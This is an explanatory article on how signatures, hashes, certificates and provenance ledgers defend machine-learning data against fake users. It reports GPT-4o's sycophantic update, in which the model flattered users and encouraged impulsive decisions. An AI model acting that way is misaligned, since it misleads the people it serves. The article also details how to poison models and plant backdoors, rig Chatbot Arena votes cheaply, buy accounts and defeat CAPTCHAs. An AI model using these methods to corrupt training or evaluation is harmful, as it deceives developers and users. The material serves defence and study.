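# Cryptographic authentication of data sources as a defence against fake users in machine learning

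## Fake users and what authentication can show

Cryptographic authentication of data sources means attaching to each piece of data a mathematical proof of where it came from, so that a machine learning system can check the source before learning from the data. The source might be a device, an account or a verified person. The method matters most when developers train or evaluate models on user-generated data, such as text, ratings, votes, labels, uploads and model updates. Developers rarely know who a system's users are, and one operator can run many accounts.

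A fake user is an account that does not represent a separate real person. It may be run by a script or by a person who already has another account. In a Sybil attack, someone gains extra influence by controlling many identities that a system counts as separate. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* introduced the term in 2002 for networks of computers with no central server. Data poisoning means contributing data chosen to change what a model learns. It differs from a Sybil attack because a person can poison data with a single genuine account, and fake accounts may serve other purposes, such as raising a follower count.

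Fake accounts make poisoning more dangerous because they multiply whatever the poisoner contributes. Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023), in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, distinguish untargeted poisoning, which makes a model worse overall, from targeted poisoning, which aims to cause a particular error. A targeted attacker might swap the labels of two classes of image, or plant a backdoor so that the model assigns any picture with, say, a small square in the corner to a class of the attacker's choice.

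### From a thumbs-up to a changed model

When a user taps the thumbs-up button on an answer from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, the company stores the rating with the entire related conversation and removes the link to the user's ID before using it. This protects the user's privacy, but the people training the model then can't tell whether forty thumbs-ups came from forty accounts or from one, unless someone counts the accounts first.

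Companies seldom describe in detail what they do with user feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is an exception, and describes the whole process for Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. The team used a heart emoji, the "Love Reaction", which users can leave by pressing and holding on a message. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. The team marked each response 1 if it had a heart and 0 if not, and assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. Because hearts are so rare, they raised the share of hearted responses in the dataset to 10%.

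They trained a reward model on these examples by adapting a language model with 8 billion parameters to predict the probability that a user will leave a heart. The chatbot itself had 70 billion parameters. It generated four candidate answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the training adjusted the chatbot towards the highest-scoring answer. Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, applied to their own sets of prompts, counterbalanced the reward for hearts. After about 10,000 training steps, Han and colleagues tested the resulting versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, and a milder version received 9.7% more. Training too hard for hearts also produced a chatbot that ended its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

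Raising hearts from 0.1% to 10% of the data gives each one roughly a hundred times the weight it has in ordinary traffic, which could help anyone holding a stock of fake accounts. The resulting sample has about 100,000 positive examples, so a few thousand coordinated taps would make up several per cent of them if they reached that sample. Filtering might not catch these taps. Han and colleagues tried removing some unsafe examples with a classifier, saw little benefit, and in the end applied no major filter and kept the adversarial examples, relying on the safety reward to compensate. A safety reward can penalise dangerous answers, but it would hardly penalise praise for one brand of vitamins. Han and colleagues did not simulate an attack, so how far fake hearts could have moved the model is unknown.

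There is better evidence that feedback buttons can help make a deployed model behave badly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists, among the changes in that update, a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal. The account does not mention fake users.

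### Other ways in

Recommender systems learn from ratings, but few users submit them. Mohaisen and Kim (2013), in *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses*, estimate that about 1% of honest users vote on even a very popular item. On a service with a million honest users, just over 10,000 fake accounts can therefore outvote all the honest voters on such an item.

Crowdsourced labelling is open to the same trick on a smaller scale. Developers ask several workers to label the same image or sentence and keep the majority's answer. If five accounts label an item and one worker owns three of them, that worker decides the label.

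In federated learning the data never leaves the user. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the altered model, and a server averages what it receives. In the original version, which Werthenbach and Pouwelse set out, the new model is

w(t+1) = Σᵢ (|Dᵢ| / |D|) · wᵢ(t)

where wᵢ(t) is the model from phone i in round t, |Dᵢ| is the amount of data on that phone and |D| is the total across all phones. A hundred fake phones contribute a hundred terms to the sum. The server cannot look for poisoned examples, since keeping the examples out of its reach is the purpose of the design.

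The loosest arrangement is scraping, where developers copy posts from public websites. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) reports that the training data for PaLM, a Google language model of 2022, was 50% social media conversations, 27% webpages, 13% books and 4% Wikipedia. Developers use such text, the paper explains, because there is so much of it. A billion people writing 300 words a day produce about 10¹⁵ words in a decade, a hundred times more than all books together. A developer who scrapes a post never enrolled its author, and so depends on whatever checks the website made when the account was opened.

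### How many fake accounts there are

Meta (2026) told a committee of the UK Parliament that it took action against about 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025, and that its automated systems found 99.9% of these before any user reported them. The quarterly total had ranged from 687 million to 1.4 billion over the preceding year or so.

Those are the accounts Meta caught, and the company also estimates how many remain. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, states that less than 5% of the daily active people on its services in the fourth quarter of 2025 consisted solely of "violating" accounts, meaning accounts meant for uses that break its terms, such as bots and spam. Meta (2026) reported 3.58 billion daily active people in its results for that quarter, so the estimate amounts to fewer than about 180 million.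 Meta's *Annual Report 2024* gave a figure of less than 3%. Meta attributes the rise to a change of method, so the rise is not evidence that fake accounts became more common.

The estimate also leaves out much of what matters for a Sybil attack. Meta does not count a person who it believes has one acceptable active account, however many violating accounts that person also runs, so twenty sock puppets belonging to a real Facebook user add nothing to the 5%. To work out which accounts share an owner, Meta uses machine learning models that draw on signals such as device information, IP addresses and user names. It calibrates the models against user surveys and warns that the true numbers may differ significantly. Even a company with some of the world's richest data on its users can only estimate how many people it has. None of these figures measures how many fake accounts leave feedback that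 reaches a model.

### The cryptographic tools

Authentication would replace some of that guesswork with checks. It relies mainly on four tools, which a single record can illustrate. In this example, a user named Maria has rated a chatbot's answer, and her phone has stored the record "answer 5512: thumbs up".

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing "up" to "down" in Maria's record produces a very different fingerprint. Nobody knows a feasible way to construct a second record with the same fingerprint.

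A digital signature ties the record to a key. Maria's phone generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. It computes a third number, the signature, from the record and the private key. The chatbot company checks the signature against the public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the record or signed it with a different key.

So far the company has a key but doesn't know whose it is. It can learn this from a certificate, which is a statement, signed by a third party, that a given public key belongs to a given holder. For example, Maria's university might sign a statement that this key belongs to Maria, an enrolled student. The company then has to trust the university to have checked, instead of having to trust Maria.

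But Maria's certificate has her name on it, so showing it would identify her. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Maria has two balls, identical except that one is red and one is green, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. The friend hides the balls behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, and brings them out again. Maria then says whether her friend swapped them. If the balls were identical, Maria could only guess, and she would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million (1 in 2²⁰), so after twenty correct answers the friend is convinced that the colours differ, though she still can't tell which ball is red. Using more complex mathematics, Maria's phone can similarly prove that it holds a valid certificate from the university without revealing which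 one. Because these proofs are anonymous, two of them might come from two students or from Maria twice, so cryptographers add other devices, such as nullifiers, to detect repeats.

### Unaltered, from this key, from a new person

Authenticating data does not show that it comes from real users, though the two are easily confused. Going from one to the other involves at least three separate claims, and a system can establish one of them without any evidence for the next.

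Integrity is the claim that data has not changed since some earlier moment. If a research group publishes a file of film ratings with the file's hash, anyone who downloads the file can confirm that it is identical to the one the group published. The hash will match even if a bot wrote a tenth of the ratings before the group computed the hash.

Origin is the claim that data came from the holder of a particular key, or from the device that contains it. Signatures establish origin very well, but this does little against Sybil attacks because keys are free to create. A laptop can generate a thousand key pairs in moments and sign one thumbs-up with each, and all thousand signatures will be valid. Douceur recognised this early, noting that an identity made by hashing a public key is unforgeable, but that most earlier research on electronic identity had dealt with forgery and persistence rather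 than whether two identities belong to different parties. Locking the key inside a phone's hardware makes each identity more expensive, but a person with thirty phones still has thirty keys.

Uniqueness is the claim that the source is a person the system has not already counted. This cannot be calculated from the data. Someone has to compare people with one another or with a register, and the result has to stay attached to what each person contributes. A service that verifies its users carefully at sign-up but stores their ratings unsigned has no protection if an intruder edits the database.

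Even together, these checks cannot show whether the data is true or well meant. A verified person, counted exactly once, can approve a wrong answer about a drug dose because she believes it or because she wants others to believe it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual listed homosexuality as a mental illness up to the 1980s; a signed copy would have passed every check described here.

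### Why somebody has to vouch

Verifying that each user is unique would hinder a Sybil attacker most. Douceur showed that this is impracticable without a central authority to vouch for the match between identities and the parties behind them. Without one, Sybil attacks are always possible, except under assumptions about resources and coordination that no large system meets.

His argument starts from the premise that a computer can observe strangers only through their messages. Two identities can prove directly that they are separate only by doing something that one machine could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. The puzzles have to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with a thousand times that participant's computing power can pass as a thousand participants. The tests also have to be simultaneous, because otherwise the attacker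 can solve one puzzle after another under new names and create unlimited identities. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers makes things worse. If q members must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker who already has q identities accepted can admit any number of others. If honest members also run their tests at different times, even an attacker with minimal resources can present a different identity to each group of q members. With 10,000 honest members and three needed to vouch for each newcomer, that attacker can create 3,333 identities.

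To keep out fake users without a central authority, a system would need participants with nearly equal resources who all test each other at the same time. Each newcomer would also need more participants to vouch for it than there are faulty participants in the whole network. Douceur judged that these conditions could not be justified as assumptions or achieved in practice.

He was writing about networks with no central authority. A chatbot company is in a slightly better position because it controls its own service and doesn't have to coordinate its tests with anyone. But its users still own very unequal machines and sign up on different days, and the company cannot tell who is behind an account just from running the server. Some researchers defend puzzles and similar tests as a minimal barrier, since they make each account take more effort to create. Mohaisen and Kim answer that a smaller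 number of fakes is often enough, as in a recommender where 1% can win the vote.

Many systems rely on an authority without acknowledging it. A service that identifies computers by IP address depends on the bodies that allocate addresses, and one that asks for a phone number depends on phone companies. Douceur warned that this protection can disappear when the body providing it changes something for unrelated reasons. His example was a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses that would have undone much of the central allocation one storage system relied on. An explicit certifier at least knows that others depend on it. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* credits Douceur with proving that trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks entirely, but notes that the authority must ensure each party gets exactly one identity and that Douceur offered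 no method for doing so.

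## What an attack costs when accounts are cheap

Authentication can help even when it cannot keep out every fake user, because it makes an attack more expensive. If an account costs a dollar, an attacker who needs two thousand must spend $2,000, while an honest user already has the one account they need.

The best-studied example is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public website that ranks language models by its visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names and adds the vote to its leaderboard. The votes are mainly used to evaluate models, but they can also reach training. Arena's leaderboard policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, provides for sharing conversations with companies that test unreleased models there, to help them improve those models.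 A lot of money now depends on the ranking. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major lab uses Arena and that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

### Recognising a model by its answers

Someone who wants to promote a particular model on Arena first has to work out which answers come from that model. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested two ways to do this. Asking "Who are you?" identified every model they tested more than 90% of the time. But models tended to give only a family name, such as Llama, and Arena already discarded votes on answers that mentioned a model's name.

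The other way relied on word choice. The team took 200 prompts in each of eight categories, including English chat, Persian chat and mathematics, and collected 50 answers to each prompt from each of 22 models. For each prompt and target model, they trained a simple classifier on word counts, using 50 answers from the target and 50 from other models and holding back a fifth of them for testing. Guessing would have been right half the time. On English prompts, the classifier identified GPT-4o mini with 95.8% accuracy, compared with 68% using answer length alone. With well-chosen prompts, accuracy passed 95% for most models.

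Huang and colleagues then simulated the attack on a copy of the leaderboard built from 1,670,250 real votes by 477,322 users. They assumed an attacker who recognised the target with 95% accuracy, voted for or against it whenever it seemed to appear, and otherwise didn't vote. They counted votes separately from interactions, which included every prompt submitted, with or without a vote.

Moving a top-five model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes. The paper gives this as a general rule, but its results include two exceptions. Moving up from fourth place to third took 1,236 votes, and moving down from third to fourth took 3,125. The third-placed model already had 77,509 votes, the most of the five, which made its rating harder to shift. Raising the fifth-placed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to first took 3,127 votes. Casting them required 206,000 interactions, because Arena chose the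 pairs almost at random and the target appeared in about one in 66 conversations. Near the bottom of the table, raising a model from 129th to 125th took 381 votes and 24,000 interactions.

### Votes on other models

In this attack nearly all the conversations are wasted. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a use for them. Arena calculates its ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the gap between their ratings:

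P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Qᵢ − Qⱼ)/s))

Here Qᵢ and Qⱼ are the two ratings and s sets the scale. Arena chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes together, so each rating depends on the others. Suppose an attacker wants to promote model T, which has mostly beaten model B. A vote for B over a third model raises B's rating, which also raises T's because T's wins over B now count for more. The attacker can also vote against the model ranked just above T, whichever opponent it faces.

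Min and colleagues tested this on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. In the easiest setting, the attacker could see the models' names and had 20,000 battles. Voting only in the target's own battles raised it four places on average, while voting in every battle raised it about ten. Even when the target never appeared in the attacker's battles, rigged votes on other models raised it five or six places. In a more realistic test, with 25 models whose names the attacker had to guess, the average gain was three to five places.

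Min and colleagues conclude that hundreds of rigged votes can be enough to improve a model's rank, whereas every change in rank that Huang and colleagues reported took at least 9,000 interactions. But the models in Min and colleagues' main tests started at around 92nd place on average, so reaching first place could take far more votes.

### False reports to Gmail

Both studies used simulations, and Arena stated in Huang and colleagues' paper that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the real leaderboard. Google has seen attackers try something similar on Gmail's spam filter. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" so that the filter would learn to let similar messages through. Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research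 at Google, does not say how many accounts they used or how the attempts affected the filter.

Bursztein advises developers to make sure that no small group of users or internet addresses supplies much of the training data, for example by limiting how many examples each user can contribute. Such a limit, which developers can also build into training itself, fails if attackers can easily pose as more users, as Bursztein saw them do. He says a major reason black markets in accounts and addresses grew is that many companies had begun to limit how often each account or address could act.

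The limit would also have done little in another case he describes, from 2017, when 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app. If each rating came from a different person, there were no fake users to remove.

### Pricing the attack

Huang and colleagues put the attacker's expenses into a formula:

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector

N is the number of actions the attack needs, and m is the most that one account can perform. Dividing N by m gives the number of accounts, which the brackets round up to a whole number. Each account costs c_account, and each action may have its own price, c_action, such as the fee for getting a puzzle solved. The last term, c_detector, is the one-off cost of learning to recognise the target model.

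The detector would cost an estimated $440. Fifty answers of 512 tokens (word fragments) cost about 13 cents from a commercial model and about 5 cents from an open one. For 10 commercial and 20 open models, that comes to about $2.20 per prompt, or $440 for 200 prompts. On a site with no defences, the attacker would need only one account, so the detector would be nearly the entire cost. Arena has always had some defences, including bot detection, so an attack there would have cost more. A company promoting its own model could spend even less on recognising it, because it could log the model's answers and look for matches.

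The table shows an illustrative case based on the 206,000 interactions that moved the fifth-ranked model to first place, assuming the detector costs $440 and actions are free.

| Actions allowed per account | Accounts needed | Total at $0.10 an account | Total at $20 an account |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No limit | 1 | $440.10 | $460 |
| 1,000 | 206 | $460.60 | $4,560 |
| 100 | 2,060 | $646 | $41,640 |
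| 10 | 20,600 | $2,500 | $412,440 |

A login requirement and a rate limit (a cap on how much each account can do) work only together. An attacker who faces no cap can buy one $20 account and use it 206,000 times. A cap does little without a login, because an attacker who reaches it can come back as a new visitor, perhaps from a new internet address, for very little money. Even with both, a cap of 100 actions per account adds only about $206 if accounts cost ten cents each.

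An attacker can also reduce the cost by spreading the attack over a longer period, because rate limits usually reset and the formula doesn't specify how long the attack lasts. If 100 actions is a daily limit, an attacker who takes 30 days can perform 3,000 actions with each account and needs only 69 accounts. At $20 per account, the total falls from $41,640 to $1,820, although other people's votes would be changing the leaderboard in the meantime. A cap on each account's total influence over a ranking or training run would stop attackers from saving money this way. It would also restrict the most active honest users, and Huang and colleagues want the limit high enough to restrict them as little as possible. They suggest basing it on the observed behaviour of honest users, for instance by setting it at the median.

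Detecting suspicious voters has much the same effect as lowering m, since the attacker loses an account and has to buy another. Huang and colleagues proposed a statistical test that compares each user's votes with the preferences of ordinary users. The test could detect an attacker who voted at random whenever the target was absent, but not one who followed the public ranking in those battles. Arena could expose attackers who copy the ranking by publishing a slightly altered version, but larger alterations would make the leaderboard less accurate for everyone else.

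When Min and colleagues tried the same test on their own attack, mixing in about 20% normal votes cut the detection rate to 20% and reduced the improvement in rank by less than 15%. Because an attacker with many accounts can keep each one inconspicuous, they also tried judging votes instead of voters, using a filter that discarded results that past votes made unlikely. Even when the filter discarded every loss by a model with more than a 70% chance of winning, the attack gained six or seven places, compared with about ten without the filter. A filter that strict also discards honest votes when a weaker model gives the better answer.

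### The market for accounts

A realistic price for a basic account is ten cents. Many platforms text a code to a new user's phone, and vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell access to these codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) introduced an index of these vendors' prices. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), by Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues, analysed the index in *Science*, covering 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The prices below are averages for the year to July 2025. The last column applies them to the illustrative attack with 100 actions per account.

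| Country of the phone number | Average price per verification | Total cost of the attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Japan | $4.93 | $10,596 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $7,114 |
| United States | $0.26 | $976 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $646 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $605 |

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. These rules protect a service only if it requires local numbers. If a leaderboard accepts phone numbers from any country, an attacker can buy them wherever they are cheapest.

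The same effect appears before elections. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of fake accounts rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, where other users can see which country a phone number comes from. Prices on Facebook and Instagram showed no such link, and an account registered in one country can easily pass as local in another on those platforms.

Advertised prices leave out some of the cost. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked only 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. They attributed much of the difference to virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to recognise and block. If the first vendor charges for failures, each working account costs almost five times the advertised price. But one SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the card's cost from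 sought-after services such as Facebook and Telegram and treat sales for the rest as extra profit. A small service that trains on its users' ratings may therefore be cheap to attack even where SIM cards are expensive.

Governments can reduce the supply of fake accounts. The United Kingdom outlawed SIM farms in April 2025. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors had stopped selling Russian verifications by September 2025, but they still sold verifications for other countries.

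Accounts that have passed stronger checks are on sale too. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* lists Google Ads accounts for £5 to €300, and TikTok accounts advertised as having passed China's real-name registration. Stricter enrolment may well move a service closer to the $20 column, but it doesn't remove the market. Attackers may even be able to rent credentials that are given only to real people.

### Charging for each action

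Online services can also raise the cost of each action, usually with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Commercial solvers, some automated and some apparently employing people, complete CAPTCHAs for a fee. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested seven of these solvers on websites built for the experiment. All seven passed Google's reCAPTCHA v2, which can require visitors to pick out pictures from a grid, in all 100 trials. The six that supported Cloudflare's Turnstile, which checks the visitor's browser, also passed it every time.

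Prices ranged from $0.10 to $5.00 per thousand tests. A test before each of the 206,000 interactions would add between $21 and $1,030 to the cost of the attack on Arena's first place. If the site tested people only when they voted, the 3,127 tests would cost less than $16.

AI agents can solve many puzzles themselves. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) concludes that the protection from many current systems has "effectively collapsed" against advanced agents, and proposes new puzzles based on tasks that agents still do badly. In one example, an agent given a jigsaw scrolled around and pressed Submit without moving any pieces. New puzzles may hold agents back for a while, but attackers can pay people to solve them. One of the services that Ousat and colleagues tried passed the hard version of hCaptcha, another picture test, in every trial.

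Many websites have stopped showing puzzles and now judge visitors in the background. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 gives each visit a score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the default pass mark. Ousat and colleagues found it on 24,073 of the 35,786 websites where they detected one of four common anti-bot systems. The solving services did much worse against it, passing 23% of the time on average. AI agents in a fresh browser scored 0.1 and never passed. The same agents scored between 0.7 and 1.0 in an ordinary Chrome browser signed in to a Google account with a history of normal use, but signing in to a newly created Gmail account made no difference to the score.

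Once the agents had the established account, the scoring system added no measurable cost to further attempts, and the researchers could reuse the account unchanged on test sites with other defences. The cost had moved from c_action to c_account, which an attacker can spread over many visits. The researchers already had the account, so they didn't measure the cost of acquiring one. They also didn't find out how long it would keep its good score under heavy use, because they ran at most 100 attempts with each combination of agent and model in this part of the study. They recommend tying trust to something an attacker can't easily transfer, such as a particular device.

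Huang and colleagues suggested a measure that would cost attackers more. Arena could ignore or give less weight to votes on previously used prompts, which would force the attacker to write new ones. They estimated that each new prompt would cost $2.20, because their method needs a separate detector for every prompt. The total for 206,000 interactions would be $453,200.

Min and colleagues' results undermine this estimate. They trained a single classifier on answers to 4,000 prompts from each of 25 models, which took a few hours on two graphics processors. It picked the right model 79% of the time on prompts that were not in its training data. For the three models they checked on the real Arena site, it correctly identified between 22 and 30 out of every 30 answers to unfamiliar prompts. An attacker needs to train such a classifier only once and can then write as many new prompts as the attack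 requires.

### What Arena asks of voters

When Huang and colleagues published their study, Arena was adding logins and reCAPTCHA. By April 2026, Arena required an account to talk to a chosen model, compare named models side by side, or use its image and video sections. People can sign up with a Google account or an email address that isn't temporary. Arena doesn't list anonymous text battles, which produce the votes for the main ranking, among the features that need a login. In its *FAQ*, Arena invites visitors to submit "as many prompts and votes as you'd like".

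Arena limits how often visitors can use each model and the site as a whole, with higher limits for people who log in. In August 2026 it was experimenting with a daily usage allowance, but battles in its text and code sections didn't count towards it. The leaderboard policy sets no identity requirement for voters. Arena's published rules don't tie each vote to a distinct person, though it may well run checks that it doesn't describe there.

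The risk is probably highest for new models. Arena can list a model once it has 1,000 votes, although it usually waits for more, so a few hundred fake votes could make up a large share of the total. Arena may also show new models more often than others, in which case an attacker would waste fewer conversations on other models. Established models may be harder to move than they were in the two studies, because Arena, then called LMArena, had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models by May 2025.

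TTS Arena, a smaller leaderboard for speech models, has stricter rules. Its *Voting* page requires voters to sign in with an account that is at least 30 days old at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A vote changes the public ratings only if the voter uses an unedited sentence from TTS Arena's own collection. An attacker therefore has to buy or prepare accounts in advance, and can't write a prompt designed to reveal the target model.

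Doing the same would reduce the number of fake votes in Arena's ranking, but the ranking might represent ordinary use less well. Huang and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous. Some might avoid asking about their health or their employer, and others might not sign up at all.

Logins also have little effect on an attacker who can afford to hire people. Huang and colleagues concede that stopping a well-resourced attacker completely would be "almost unfeasible", because the attacker could pay many users to cast votes that look legitimate. Making fake accounts more expensive therefore stops adding protection once hiring real people is cheaper. If a fake account costs $20 and a real person will cast the same hundred votes for $15, the attacker will hire the person.

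## Signing datasets and tracing records to their source

Making accounts more expensive deters attackers before they contribute anything, but the data still needs protection from tampering while people store it, share it and train on it. The most direct protection is to sign the whole dataset. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, a 2021 paper by the Microsoft researchers Stokes, England and Kane, proposed a system for this called VAMP as an alternative to statistical detection, which misses some poisoned data and flags some good data. VAMP lets a trainer confirm that a dataset is exactly the one its creator published, and it offers the same check for the training software and the finished model.

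### From the dataset's creator to the trainer

Suppose a research group publishes a file of half a million rated chatbot answers, and a company wants to train on it. They would use VAMP as follows.

1. The group computes hashes of the answers and of the ratings, which serve as labels.
2. It puts the hashes in a manifest, a small record that also holds an identifier for the dataset and pointers to any earlier datasets the group built on.
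3. It signs the manifest with its private key. A certificate authority, the kind of organisation that vouches for websites, has already certified that the matching public key belongs to the group.
4. It embeds the manifest in the dataset, saves it in the same folder (the manifest for training.csv is training.csv.man) or uploads it to VAMP's database. VAMP records each uploaded manifest, or its hash, in a public ledger and issues a receipt.
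5. Before training, the company checks the signature, hashes its own copy of the data and compares the results with the manifest.

The company then signs a manifest for its model that links to the dataset's manifest. Anyone who fine-tunes the model can add another manifest, so a later user can trace the model back to everything that went into it.

The ledger is a list that anyone can audit and that can't be rewritten unnoticed. It also preserves the order in which people published items. A signature alone can't reliably establish that order, because its date comes from the signer's clock, which a dishonest signer can set to any day.

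If a large file has a single hash, the trainer has to read the whole file before the check gives any result, and a mismatch doesn't show which part has changed. VAMP can instead cut the file into chunks of equal length and hash each one. This method comes from AMP, an earlier Microsoft system for authenticating news photos and video. AMP might use chunks of 256 kilobytes. At that size, a one-terabyte dataset has about four million chunks, and their hashes take up roughly 120 megabytes.

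*AMP* (England, Malvar et al., 2020) also describes a way to start checking before all the hashes have arrived. The method builds a Merkle tree by hashing the chunk hashes together in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on up to a single top hash. Someone who trusts the top hash can check any one chunk with just the neighbouring hash from each level, or about 22 hashes for four million chunks.

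Training programs usually read data in small batches of, say, 64 examples and shuffle the batches on every pass. Stokes and colleagues therefore suggest hashing each batch separately, which lets the program check each one as it loads. Lines of text differ in length, so the manifest also has to list where each batch starts and ends. But people training models normally choose the batch size by experiment, so a dataset's creator would have to compute a separate set of hashes for every size someone might want.

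Stokes and colleagues report no measurements of their own and refer readers to AMP's. In England and colleagues' tests, the ledger accepted between about 30,000 and 57,000 entries per second, with average delays of 80 to 248 milliseconds. They expected to need at most a billion entries a day, or 11,575 per second. Even the slowest configuration could take about 2.6 billion a day, so the ledger could probably record individual users' ratings as well as whole datasets. These tests measured speed, and neither team tried the system on a poisoned dataset.

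### Signed after the bots have posted

VAMP addresses data tampering by insiders and by attackers who intercept data as it crosses a network. If an employee at a labelling firm flips a thousand labels after the creator has signed the dataset, the hashes no longer match and the trainer can reject the dataset. This protection is worth having for a company that buys data from several suppliers, and it costs little.

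Signing a dataset does almost nothing to protect against fake users, because they add their data before anyone signs it. If a forum signs a collection that already contains bots' posts, the signature, ledger entry and hashes will all pass the trainer's checks.

The same limit applies if the forum removes the bots first and signs a record of the removal. England and colleagues point out that a signed record of a transformation doesn't guarantee that anyone carried it out faithfully. Their example for AMP is a distribution company that presents an unrelated video as a compressed copy of the original. Likewise, a trainer who uses the forum's filtered data has to trust the forum's honesty and its skill at removing bots.

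### Swapped pictures and well-timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks on public datasets. They show how much the protection from hashing depends on when the data is first hashed.

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses from which users must download the images themselves. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses with captions. Some of the domain names have since expired, and anyone can buy them and put up different pictures. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maintainer and its later users see different things at the same address. For $60 a year, they could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. They bought a few expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any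 images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

An attacker would need far fewer than 40,000 pictures. On a private copy of LAION-400M, the researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) and left the captions alone, because a real attacker could not change them. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of cases. A different set of 1,000 replacements made a safety filter reject a chosen picture as explicit more than 90% of the time. The researchers searched two datasets for signs that someone had already used the attack and found none.

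Hashes stop an attacker from replacing pictures after their addresses have been listed in a dataset. The maintainer stores a hash of each picture when adding its address to the list, and the downloading program discards any picture whose hash doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the datasets began to include hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the most popular download program.

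Hashes help only if they cover the right data and someone checks them. One LAION release included hashes of each image's URL and caption but not of the image itself, so a swapped image would have passed the check. Two older face datasets did include image hashes, but of six popular download scripts examined for each, only one per dataset could verify them.

Strict checking also throws away a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 dataset Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize, crop and recompress images, and any such change produces a new hash. A trainer who insisted on exact matches would lose about 62% of the images still online. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same after small changes, would keep more of them, but attackers can design a poisoned image to have the same perceptual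 hash as the original.

The other attack works on Wikipedia, which anyone can edit and which many language models are trained on. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, so a false edit made at a random time will probably be gone before anyone collects the page. But trainers usually use copies of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes twice a month, and the program that makes these copies goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Carlini and colleagues could use the previous copy to predict when the program would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker can make a false edit just before then, and it will stay in the published copy even if editors reverse it an hour later.

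The researchers call this frontrunning and estimate that it could have put false edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers didn't edit any pages, and they expect that limits on editing and bans on IP addresses would keep a real attacker well below these rates.

Hashes and signatures don't prevent this attack. Even if Wikipedia signed each copy, a poisoned article would pass verification, because the false text was on the page when the program read it. Allowing time for review does help. Carlini and colleagues suggest copying the articles in random order over 24 hours. They calculate that this would protect 89.5% of articles from a single malicious edit, given that editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each copy back for a day and apply any corrections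 that trusted moderators make in the meantime. The 89.5% figure depends on the attacker not using Sybil accounts to restore the false text each time an editor removes it, so a defence based on timing also needs some limit on fake users.

### Official guidance

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a standard for signed labels, called Content Credentials, on photos and videos. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends these labels to datasets and models, and cites VAMP as the source for the attacks it covers. A dataset in a single file gets one credential, which contains the file's hash. For a dataset of many files, a top-level credential lists each file as an ingredient. Most dataset formats have no room for a credential, so the creator can keep it in a separate "sidecar" file.

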